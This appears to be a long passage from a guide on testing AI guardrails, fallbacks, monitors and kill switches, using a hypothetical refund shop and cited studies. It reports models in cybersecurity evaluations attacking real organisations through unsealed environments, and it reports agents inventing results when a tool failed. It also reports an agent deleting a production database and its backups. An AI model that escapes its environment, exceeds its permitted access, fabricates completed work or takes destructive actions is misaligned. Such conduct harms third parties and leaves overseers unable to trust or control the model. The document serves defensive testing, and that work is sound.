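| The monitor raises an alert | 11 of 12 |
| Someone answers within ten minutes | 9 of 12 |
| That person decides to pause the run | 7 of 12 |
| The run pauses before the deadline | 6 of 12 |

The monitor works in 92% of the drills, but the shop stops the harm in time in only half of them. Most of the failures come after the alert, so a better monitor would help little. The shop should first find out why two alerts went unanswered and staff dismissed two others. Perhaps the night shift has no access to the order records, or nobody is sure who may stop a run that is earning money. OpenAI's plan addresses this problem by naming the teams that must respond and specifying who can decide to pause or restart an activity.

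With 12 drills, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 25% to 75%. Full drills take staff time, so the shop can run automated tests of the monitor more often. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. But such probes provide little evidence about the people in the system, and developers have published less about that part. Anthropic states in both its February and April reports that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch a misbehaving model.

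Some drills should be false alarms, such as an alert about three refunds to one customer for three different broken kettles. Staff should check the orders and let the run continue. Without these drills, a team could get a perfect score by pausing every run that triggers an alert.

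## How do you find out that a guardrail has stopped working?

The refund shop's guardrail missed 10 of the 200 seeded drafts because it misclassified them. A guardrail can also miss a draft that it never checks. The seeded test can't detect this second kind of failure because the tester sends every draft directly to the guardrail.

If the guardrail checks a share c of all drafts and misses a share m of the unsafe ones it checks, the share of unsafe drafts that get through is

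1 − c(1 − m)

Suppose the shop starts to handle emails as well as chats, and the new email program sends payments directly to the payment tool, bypassing the guardrail. If emails make up 10% of the drafts, 14.5% of unsafe drafts now get through (1 − 0.9 × 0.95). That is about three every two days instead of one, although the guardrail's measured miss rate is still 5%.

### How a draft escapes the check

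A new route is only one of the possible causes:

- The guardrail crashes or takes too long, and the program treats the missing verdict as "safe".
- A developer adds a tool or a route and forgets to connect it to the guardrail.
- The guardrail reads only the first few pages of a long text, and the violation comes later.
- The guardrail returns an error message or garbled text. The program looks only for the word "unsafe", doesn't find it, and carries on.
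- An employee or an update changes a setting.
- Someone switches the guardrail off for a test and forgets to switch it back on.

Customers are unlikely to complain about any of these faults, so they can last a long time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a news article about Anthropic's August risk report, describes a guardrail failure that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer, and no test of the classifiers' accuracy could have revealed the problem.

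Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on whether Sonnet 5 flagged the right conversations, since nobody could read all the others. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has similar undiscovered gaps, and no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards.

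### Fail open or fail closed, action by action

When no verdict arrives, the system has to do something with the draft. The shop can decide separately for each type of action whether to fail open or fail closed:

| Draft | Without a verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a product question | send it and log the missing verdict | the shop can correct a wrong answer later |
| Reply with details from an order | hold it | the shop can't take back another customer's data |
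| Refund payment | hold it | the money is hard to recover |

Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 daily drafts are answers to product questions. A one-hour outage affects about 417 drafts. If they all fail closed, they go to a human queue that normally receives about five an hour from the guardrail. With the choices in the table, about 167 product answers go out unchecked and staff receive the other 250 drafts.

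Letting every draft through for an hour would avoid the backlog and release an average of only 0.4 unsafe drafts, provided that outages are unrelated to unsafe drafts. But a customer who discovers that a very long message makes the guardrail time out can cause an outage for a request that the guardrail should block.

Bhavsar recommends failing closed for safety checks when a guardrail times out, but failing open, with prominent alerts, when it takes longer than 200 milliseconds. A slow guardrail meets both conditions. The 200-millisecond limit makes sense for chat, where people notice a delay, but a refund can wait ten seconds. A developer who applied the limit to payments would give dishonest customers a way around the check.

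The shop should write these choices down. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards institute, covers this in control SI-17. Under that control, an organisation lists possible failures, such as a lost connection between critical components, and sets a procedure for each. The procedure includes alerting the operators and telling them exactly what to do next, which may be to do nothing.

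### Breaking the guardrail on purpose

The software may not follow the written choice. To check, the shop can set up a copy of its system with a dummy payment service that records every payment order. A tester then breaks the guardrail in different ways and submits a product question and a refund request each time.

| Fault | Mistake that it can expose |
|---|---|
| The guardrail is offline | The program ignores the connection error and pays |
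| The verdict takes 60 seconds | The payment goes out when the time limit expires, or before the verdict arrives |
| The verdict is empty, garbled or "unsure" | The program stops a payment only if it reads "unsafe" |
| The draft is too long for the guardrail to read in full | The guardrail approves the part it has read |
| The guardrail comes back after an outage | The program releases the held payments without checking them |

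Most of these tests can use a valid refund request, because no payment should go out without a verdict from the guardrail. Only the overlong draft needs to contain a real violation, near its end. The product question should get an answer every time. If it doesn't, the guardrail is failing closed where the shop wanted it to fail open.

The tester should check the dummy payment service's records for the result. An offline guardrail writes no log, and an error message in the chat window doesn't prove that the payment stopped.

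One payment without a verdict is enough to fail the test, so the shop doesn't need the hundreds of cases it would need to measure a miss rate. A single pass is weaker evidence, because some faults depend on timing. An assistant might retry after each timeout and get the payment through on the fourth attempt, so the shop should repeat the tests on every route and under heavy traffic.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this kind of testing that wraps around an existing group of agents. It can delay, drop or shorten their messages, make a tool time out, or return a malformed response. It records runs with and without the fault in the same format, so a developer can see where they diverge.

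So far they have reported results only for delays, not for guardrails. They ran 30 programming tasks five times each under every condition. In ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, a one-second delay to a single model response made the whole run 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs probably account for much of the average. Agents also take different paths each time they do a task, which may explain part of the difference. In a simple demonstration with two agents, the same delay added only about one second. The shop should still observe the whole run when it slows down its guardrail, because the delay could push later steps past their own time limits.

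### Checking the live system

These tests show how a copy of the system behaves on one day. To notice when the live guardrail stops working, the shop can send it marker requests, which are harmless but must always be blocked. Antivirus software has had such a marker for decades in the EICAR file, a short, harmless text that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. NIST includes the same idea in its section on malicious code, where the organisation introduces code it knows to be benign, then verifies that the software detects it and that the incident report follows.

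For the shop, the marker could be a request, made 45 days after delivery, to refund one cent on a test order. If the guardrail fails, the cent goes to an account the shop owns. If the shop sends a marker every five minutes, about 35 drafts pass through the system between markers, so there is about a 3% chance that a complete failure releases an unsafe draft before the next marker reveals it. The shop has to send markers through every route, including email.

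A blocked marker, like any other block, shows little about how well the guardrail judges, and it may not show that every part of the guardrail is running. A simple date rule can block the late refund marker while the language model that looks for personal data is down. The shop therefore needs a separate marker for each part, such as a reply containing an invented customer's address to test the personal data check.

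Markers can't cover a route that nobody remembers, but the shop can detect one by comparing the number of requests with the number of verdicts. In the email example, it would find 10,000 drafts a day and only 9,000 verdicts. The two numbers must come from different places, because the guardrail's own log leaves out the requests that bypass it. Anthropic's contractor platforms handled roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, so a comparison with the model's own traffic records would have shown a large gap at once.

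The totals can match even if some drafts skip the check, for example when 100 skip it and the guardrail checks another 100 twice. It is safer to match each payment in the bank's records to an "allow" verdict with the same order number, amount and account. Better still, the payment tool could refuse any order without a matching verdict.

The shop can also set an alarm for when the guardrail stops blocking anything. It normally blocks about 11 drafts in 1,000. The chance that a working guardrail blocks none of 1,000 drafts is

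(1 − 0.0109)^1,000 ≈ 0.00002

With ten batches of 1,000 a day, that would cause about one false alarm every 16 years. The shop has to leave the markers out of the count, because blocked markers could keep the count above zero while the guardrail lets all real traffic through.

This alarm detects a complete failure well but a partial one poorly. If a tenth of the traffic bypasses the guardrail, daily blocks fall from about 109 to 98. Chance alone moves the daily figure by about 10 in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop.

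Changes to a guardrail's settings need their own check. Bhavsar suggests keeping the settings under version control, as developers do with code, so that the team has a record of each change and can test it before it takes effect. The shop could also make any guardrail that is switched off turn back on after a day, and use separate switches for blocking and logging.

All these checks fit a control that NIST calls SI-6, the verification of security and privacy functions. It has blanks for each organisation to fill in. The shop might complete them like this:

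- What to verify: the guardrail on every route to the payment tool.
- When: after every restart and release, and every five minutes.
- Whom to alert if verification fails: the employee on call.
- What the system then does: hold all payments.

SI-6 applies to computer systems in general and was not written with language models in mind. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) lists it only for high-impact systems. Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)* lists checks at least monthly under FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. If the shop's guardrail failed open just after a monthly check, about 300 unsafe drafts could take effect before the next one.

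### Isolation that nobody checked

The isolation of a test environment is also a safety control, and it can be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. Anthropic runs these exercises without the filters that protect its public products, so it relies on isolation to keep the attacks away from real targets.

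The prompt told the models that they had no internet access. In fact the machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environments. In six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In four runs it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
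- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

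Anthropic found the six runs in a review of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anyone checking the isolation by looking for visible failures could have read thousands of transcripts without seeing a problem. A much quicker test would have been to try opening an outside web page from inside the environment, since one success would have proved it was not sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The evidence was already in its records, and Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after it began to look. The Office of Rep. Casar objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

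A month later, Anthropic wrote that it had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of defence. It now wants that configuration verified before every evaluation, and by default the only outside connection allowed is to the model. The model under test should also look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This could expose flaws that checking the settings would miss, like the unknown vulnerability that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face break-in.

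Anthropic has asked outside testers who work with less protected, unreleased models to follow the same practices. Prompts should now state limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet". If a prompt falsely claims that there is no internet, the model may mistake real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic has also added to its pre-release tests a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when the environment is at fault.

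For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier stopped running in a sealed environment, people might not notice, because the network would block the same attempts. A tester can check both layers by making a harmless attempt to reach an outside address, then checking separately that the connection failed and that the classifier raised an alert.

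## How do you test a fallback?

When a guardrail blocks a draft, or the model gives no answer at all, a customer is still waiting. The refund shop could use five kinds of fallback to serve that customer or bring the task to a safe end:

| Fallback | In the refund shop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | the assistant repeats the failed call to the model or the payment tool | the customer gets the refund twice |
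| Another model | a smaller model from a different supplier takes over the chat | its payments bypass the guardrail |
| Fixed reply | "We have your request and will answer within two days" | nobody answers within two days |
| Human | an employee takes the request from the queue | requests arrive faster than staff can handle them |
| Safe stop | the assistant holds the payment and ends the task | the payment stays on hold and nobody notices |

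The shop should test the same five things in each of them:

- The fallback takes over when the normal path fails, and only then.
- The context and permissions carry over correctly.
- Its own output is good, and the guardrail still checks it.
- It can carry the load of a real outage.
- The system returns to normal without losing or repeating any work.

### Causing the failure on purpose

Ordinary use rarely puts a fallback through all this, so the shop needs fault injection, a method much older than AI agents. Engineers first used it to imitate faults in processors and memory, and later in networks and software services (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When Messages Go Wrong*). Netflix began to break parts of its live service on purpose to see whether the rest would keep working (Gupta, 2025, *ReliabilityBench*). This practice became known as chaos engineering. A live test has the advantage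 of real traffic but can harm customers, so the shop should start with the copy of its system that can't pay out money.

The tester has to choose what to break and for how long. A tool can respond too late, not respond at all, or respond on time with wrong or unusable content. A transient fault clears by itself, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one lasts until someone repairs it. A retry usually helps only with faults that clear, so a team that injects only brief timeouts will overestimate how well its fallbacks work.

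### Does the fallback take over?

A complete outage is easy to detect. Suppose the shop switches to its second model after three failed requests in a row. If the main model is down, the switch happens in about half a minute. But if a share p of requests fails at random, the average wait is

(1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p)) requests

If 5% of requests fail, the fallback takes about 8,400 requests, or 20 hours, to switch, and about 420 requests fail in that time. A rule based on the share of failures among the last 200 requests would react much sooner. The tester should therefore also inject partial failures, as well as single slow responses that should not trigger a switch.

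An agent faces a similar choice whenever one of its tools fails. It can try again, change the call, or stop and tell the user. Gupta tested this in 1,280 runs with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. The test software injected timeouts, rate limits (where a service refuses requests that come too fast), incomplete responses and changed data formats. It then checked the final state of the records, which is more reliable than asking another model whether the task looks finished.

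Agents that alternated between reasoning and action recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81%. Agents that also reviewed their own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, or 67%. Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better, but with so few faults, chance could explain the difference. Chance could also explain why the pass rate was 94% with rate limits alone and 99% with timeouts alone, since five of 80 runs failed with rate limits and one of 80 with timeouts. Gupta counted only explicit errors as faults, so the recovery rates don't cover cases where a tool returned incomplete data without an error message.

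How an error message reaches the model can matter as much as its content. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models three kinds of error: a temporary one that called for a retry, one that named a value to correct, and one that called for stopping and informing the user.

When a temporary error stayed in the tool's response, where it normally appears, five of the first six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in a note next to the user's request, the same five nearly always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors. This worked even without a hint about what to do.

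However, when the researchers removed the failed call, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool after errors that no retry could fix. It stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the note told it not to call any tool again. When they kept the failed call and added a new message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a note added after it.

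Woo and colleagues then built the last arrangement into software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a public set of tasks with planted tool failures, the software raised the success rate on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for large ones. It made no measurable difference on a second set of tasks. The gain may have been limited partly because the software had to guess the kind of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of explicit errors in ToolMaze.

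They also ran a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. The agent invented a result file in 5 of 12 runs without the software, and reported the problem in all 12 runs with it. Twelve runs is a small sample, but an invented result is a serious failure because the task looks complete. The shop can test for this by denying the assistant access to an order record and checking that it doesn't make up a delivery date.

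### Do context and permissions carry over?

If a shop's assistant has already refunded $40 on a $60 kettle when its model fails, the employee or second model that takes over needs a record of the refund. To test this, the shop can plant several facts in a conversation, such as an earlier payment, a manager's approval and a request to write in Polish. It can then interrupt the conversation and check which facts reach the employee or second model.

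Zhou and colleagues measured what happens when such information gets lost between agents working as a team. They used 100 tasks and three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each run they dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted a message, or delivered an outdated one. The fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed, though some of the tasks would also have failed without the fault.

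Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. No failures were silent when the final handover message was lost or missed its deadline, but 76.2% were silent when it arrived with part of its content missing. In one example, an agent passed on its findings without three required pieces of evidence, and the agent meant to verify them accepted the message. The answer was right, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing.

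A tester who only cuts the connection will miss a fault that is harder to notice, which is a summary that arrives incomplete. The shop should also send its staff a summary with something left out, such as the $40, and see whether they notice.

Sending the information by a second route helped more than changing the model. In teams where the evidence also went directly to the final decision-maker, 53.0% of runs with a fault succeeded, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% in two arrangements without that route. Switching to this arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while switching models fixed less than 5%. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the faults never affected the copy on the direct route. When Zhou and colleagues let the same fault reach every route, the evidence was lost. This is a reason for the shop to let staff open the original chat and the bank's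 payment record, which don't depend on the assistant's summary.

A fallback with too few permissions can't finish the task, and if it has too many, customers can get around the rules during an outage. Suppose the assistant may pay refunds of up to $100 and has to pass larger ones to a manager. A developer in a hurry may have connected the second model to the payment tool without that limit. The tester should interrupt a conversation about a $150 refund and check that the second model can't pay it either.

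A summary can also make an unproven claim look like a real approval. For example, a customer might write "your manager approved this", and the summary for the next agent might read "manager approved". The test should include a few such claims, and an approval should count only if it appears in the order record.

### Is the fallback's own answer good enough?

A completed task is weak evidence that a fallback worked. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to other software. They intercepted the traffic between agents and tools with a program that could return errors, alter data, or delay or withhold responses. They chose a realistic mix of faults by classifying 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects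 that provide such tools. Most of the reported failures were permanent, and 71% of the faults in the test mix were explicit error messages.

One experiment used two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. Of the 450 runs with faults, 420 finished, so counting every finished run as a success would give a success rate of 93%. But the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The most common result, in 56% of runs, was a finished answer of clearly lower quality.

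The agents' weakness only partly explains this low score. If a tool is permanently broken and nothing can replace it, even a perfect agent can't do the task and should say so.

According to the paper's subtitle, making a model larger does not make it more tolerant of faults. Of the runs with faults, the larger model finished 91.1% and the smaller one 95.6%, and both lost about the same share of their normal score. The study covers only two models from one family, and its margin of error is wide enough to hide a modest advantage for either. It supports the advice not to assume that a bigger model will handle broken tools better, but it doesn't prove that size never helps.

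In 27 of the runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools. In one run, it converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Iannillo and colleagues found the same behaviour in 21 runs without faults, so the faults were not its main cause. But the behaviour matters more during an outage. An assistant that normally looks up the refund deadline might state it from memory when the lookup fails, and that answer would become wrong once the shop changed its policy.

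The shop should therefore grade its fallback's answers by the same rubric as the main model's and report the result separately. Suppose the main model handles 92% of requests well and the fallback 80%. On a day with a two-hour outage, the overall score would drop only one point, to 91%, even though one in five customers during the outage would get a bad answer.

### Switching models after a safety block

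When a safety classifier blocks a request, some AI services pass it to a less capable model. The idea is that this model can still help with a harmless request but knows too little to be much help with a dangerous one. The user gets an answer instead of a refusal, which reduces the harm from a false alarm but doesn't eliminate it.

If the refund shop did this, its guardrail would send about 109 requests a day to the second model, and about 100 of them would be false alarms. The main model would have handled 92 of those false alarms well, while the second model would handle 80. About 12 more customers a day would therefore get a bad answer, but nobody would have to wait for staff.

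False alarms do more harm if a single one moves the rest of a conversation to the weaker model. If 1% of harmless messages trigger a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, 18% of harmless 20-message conversations would switch at some point (1 − 0.99^20). At 0.05%, the refusal rate that Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers, about 1% would switch. The shop should test how long a switch lasts and whether the customer learns of it. It should also record which model wrote each answer, so that the weaker model's mistakes aren't attributed to the main one.

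The 9 or 10 truly unsafe drafts a day need a separate test. A weaker model may be a sensible substitute when the danger comes from expert knowledge, but paying a refund against policy takes no expertise, and a weaker model may be easier to talk into it. Suppose the second model also produces an unsafe draft in 60% of these cases, or 5.7 a day. If the guardrail checks those drafts and misses 5%, the number of unsafe drafts that take effect rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 a day. If they bypass the guardrail, it rises to 6.2. The tester can detect this bypass by sending seeded bad requests through the whole chain, from the first block to the second model's payment call.

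### Can the fallback carry an outage?

The human queue receives about 109 blocked requests a day, and the shop's staff can handle 200. They have plenty of time for each case, so a test at this load would go well.

If the model then goes down for two hours, about 833 extra requests reach the queue, assuming 10,000 requests a day spread evenly. Staff can handle only 91 more requests a day than usual, so they need about nine days to clear the backlog. A customer who joins the queue just after the outage waits about four days (833 requests at 200 a day), so the two-day answer time promised in the fixed reply is wrong. If the outage falls in the busiest part of the day, when traffic might be twice the average, the backlog takes about 18 days to clear.

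Testing a fallback only at the shop's usual load doesn't show whether it can handle an outage. A load test would send 833 requests in two hours through the copy of the system to find out how long the last customer would wait. Staff need to answer only a sample of these requests to show how many cases an hour they can handle when the queue is long. The shop can then use that rate to calculate the last customer's wait.

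Retries need a load test too, because they add traffic when a system is already struggling. If the assistant tries each failed call four times, 417 requests an hour become about 1,670 calls. If the software library it uses also tries each call four times, the total rises to about 6,670. Making the wait longer after each attempt, and partly random, spreads the calls out.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

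On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. The driverless taxis that Waymo runs there are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go.

This human fallback worked early in the blackout. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waiting for a response added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked during smaller outages.

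*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, reports Waymo's disclosure that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, about two per car. In 96% of cases the car later drove on without anyone having to collect it, which leaves as many as 64 cases in which the car had to be retrieved.

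That 96% doesn't show how long the cars stood still or what they blocked, though it would look good in a test report. One car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked public transport in seven reported incidents. Standing still is normally safe for a car that can't decide what to do, but it became a hazard with hundreds of cars in a city full of emergency vehicles.

The next fallback, Waymo's hotline for emergency dispatchers, also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a later hearing Waymo blamed the same surge in requests from cars for both the slow hotline and the slow remote assistance.

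There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. An incident like that can serve as an unplanned test of a fallback if the company treats it as one and repeats it at a larger scale.

Waymo paused its service in the evening, and has since changed the system so that staff can tell the whole fleet about a power cut. The cars then don't need to contact remote staff at every traffic light that is out, a Waymo director told ABC7 News. Reducing these requests is probably better than hiring staff for a rare peak, but it also needs a full-scale test. SFMTA wants the regulator to require companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to rehearse them with the city, on the road if necessary.

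### Are rarely used fallbacks themselves a hazard?

Some engineers would rather have no fallback than one that rarely runs. The best-known argument for this view is Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an essay by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson. He uses "fallback" more narrowly than the table above, to mean a different mechanism that should produce the same result. This definition excludes retrying or using another copy of the same system.

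Gabrielson's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds for every product. The database couldn't keep up with the requests, so each web server got a cache, a program that keeps copies of recent results. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server began querying the database. The database locked up, which brought down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses relied on the same database, so they stopped worldwide too.

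Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds. A test with one failed cache would have passed, because the problem appeared only when many caches failed together.

Gabrielson uses cases like this to argue against fallbacks. He says they are hard to test because the conditions of a real outage are hard to reproduce. Fallbacks can themselves fail, and they often spread the damage. A fault in one can stay hidden for years, and by then the engineers who wrote the fallback have forgotten how it works. He would also ask why the shop trusts the second model in an emergency if it isn't good enough for everyday use. He recommends making the normal path more reliable instead, or running the alternative all the time.

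This argument is weaker for the refund shop than for Amazon. The shop buys its model from a supplier and can't make it more reliable, and someone has to deal with blocked drafts anyway. The human queue also runs every day, so only its behaviour under heavy load is untested. Gabrielson's description fits the second model much better, because that model might not be used for a year. During that time the supplier could change it, or the shop could change its refund policy and forget to update the second model's instructions.

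The shop can follow his advice by sending 1% of its traffic, or 100 requests a day, to the second model. If that model handles 80% of requests well, customers get about 12 extra bad answers a day. The shop can avoid this by having both models draft a reply, sending only the main model's, and grading the other. The second model's payment calls must then go to the dummy payment service. Either way, the shop would soon notice an expired password or an outdated policy, but it would not learn whether the second model can handle 417 requests an hour, because 100 a day is only about four an hour.

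### Does the system return to normal?

When the model comes back after two hours, 833 requests are waiting. If the shop held them, it can release them to the assistant instead of leaving them all to staff. The guardrail will block about nine, so the staff's backlog shrinks from nine days to an hour's work. The shop should release the requests gradually, because all 833 at once could overload a model that has only just recovered.

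The tester should also check how the assistant handles changes that happened while messages were waiting. If the refund deadline is 30 days, a customer who asked on day 30 still qualifies, even if the assistant reads the message on day 31. Another customer may have asked twice, or an employee may already have paid the refund. The test should include at least one example of each case and confirm that nobody loses a refund or gets two.

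The hardest cases are payments that were under way when something broke. Suppose the assistant orders a refund and the connection drops before the bank confirms it. If the assistant tries again, it may pay twice, but if it assumes the payment went through, the customer may get nothing. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studies this problem with software that carries out an agent's actions on a simulated ticket system. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The usual way to make an action idempotent is to give it a unique number and have the receiving system ignore any number it has already processed.

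Xu crashed the software at chosen moments, repeated requests, and caused other faults such as failed writes to disk. He ran 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. The trials used 96 stored responses from two language models, so the study tests only the software around the model. In 200 pairs of trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simple versions of the software each repeated an action 117 times, while the full version never repeated one.

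Another version kept the protection against duplicates but did not check with the ticket system after a crash. It also repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action had taken effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. The full version checked the ticket system and found the answer in all 100 cases. In the shop, a unique number would stop the second payment, but only a query to the bank would show whether the first had arrived.

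In Xu's tests, the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also didn't mark an action as complete without a stored record, so when the tester made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A shop with one payment every few seconds can tolerate the delay, but it needs a list of unresolved payments and someone to work through it. Xu's paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its many trials reuse only 24 cases. Results like 100 out of 100 therefore show that the mechanism works as designed in those cases, but they don't give a failure rate for live systems.

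Advice to retry after temporary errors helped the agents tested by Woo and colleagues, but the researchers warn that retrying is safe only for actions that change nothing or are protected against duplicates. The shop's payment tool should therefore return separate messages for "the payment failed, try again" and "the payment status is unknown, check with the bank first". To test the second message, the tester lets the dummy payment service accept a refund and cuts the connection before it can confirm. The assistant passes if the service's records show exactly one refund and the customer receives the correct status. A kill switch can leave payments in the same uncertain state.

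## How do you test a kill switch?

Before the refund shop can test its kill switch, it has to know what each setting should stop and what should carry on.

| What stops | In the refund shop | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A request | one refund | the rest of that customer's chat |
| A session | one chat, or one overnight run | all other chats |
| An agent | the refund assistant | the shop's other agents |
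| An account | everything one customer asks for | requests from other customers |
| A model | every service that uses the model | services that use other models |

A narrow stop may leave part of the problem running, and a wide one interrupts unrelated customers. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model can disrupt critical services that rely on it. Staff who can only switch off everything will hesitate to do it over one suspicious chat. The tester should therefore try every setting separately and check each time that the target stops and everything else keeps running.

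### Where does the time go?

Suppose a fault makes the assistant pay one refund every two seconds to customers who never asked for one. The number of wrong refunds is

(time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect) / time between refunds

The monitor takes 60 seconds to raise an alert, and the stop command takes 20 seconds to work. In between, an employee spends 30 minutes checking whether the alert is real, the same amount of time OpenAI gives its own staff for severe alerts. The alternative is to pause the assistant automatically and check the alert afterwards.

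| Step | Wrong refunds with a human check first | Wrong refunds with an automatic pause |
|---|---|---|
| Detect (60 seconds) | 30 | 30 |
| Decide (30 minutes or none) | 900 | 0 |
| Take effect (20 seconds) | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 940 | 40 |

A stop command that worked twice as fast would save five refunds. Halving the check would save 450.

An automatic pause also stops the assistant when the alert is false, and a half-hour pause makes about 208 customers wait. When the fault is real, checking first lets 900 refunds go out, which costs the shop $54,000 at $60 a refund. If the shop counts each customer's delay as a $1 loss, pausing first is cheaper as long as there are fewer than about 260 false alarms for every real fault. A monitor with 20 false alarms a night would reach that number in two weeks.

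The shop can avoid this problem by tying the automatic pause to a signal that is rarely wrong. The fault causes 30 refunds a minute, but the shop receives only about seven requests a minute, so counting refunds would be enough to detect it. The payment tool could also stop paying after 200 refunds in ten minutes until an employee resets it. This would limit the damage to 200 refunds even if nobody answered the alert.

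### A deletion that took nine seconds

In May 2026, Bill McDermott, the head of the software company ServiceNow, told a conference about an agent that ran into a credential error and deleted a company's production database and every backup in nine seconds. No attacker was involved. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports McDermott's account, which is second-hand, and he was promoting a kill switch at the time.

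The story is a weak argument for a stop button, because someone would have to read the alert, understand it and press the button within nine seconds, and the command would then have to work at once. Even the shop's automatic pause takes 80 seconds.

When harm can happen this quickly, the shop needs controls that act before the deletion. It can deny the assistant permission to delete records, hold every deletion until an employee approves it, and keep backups where the assistant's credentials don't work. To check these controls, a tester uses those credentials in a copy of the system to try to delete the order database and its backups. Both attempts should fail. The tester then deletes the database with an administrator's rights, restores it from the backup, and records how long the restoration takes and how many orders are missing. If the shop makes a backup every six hours, it could lose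 the records of about 2,500 requests.

### Cutting the agent off

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, in August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC tells organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt agents immediately. Stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, so staff may also need to restrict its network access quickly and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model.

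The advice makes sense because an agent has several parts, and each can keep running for a while without the others. A program on one machine sends text to the model, which often runs on a supplier's computers, and carries out the actions the model chooses.

| What the shop cuts | What ends | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's program | its next steps | other programs it has started, or a new copy if the server restarts it automatically |
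| The link to the model | new decisions | a script the assistant has already written, such as one that refunds 300 orders in a row |
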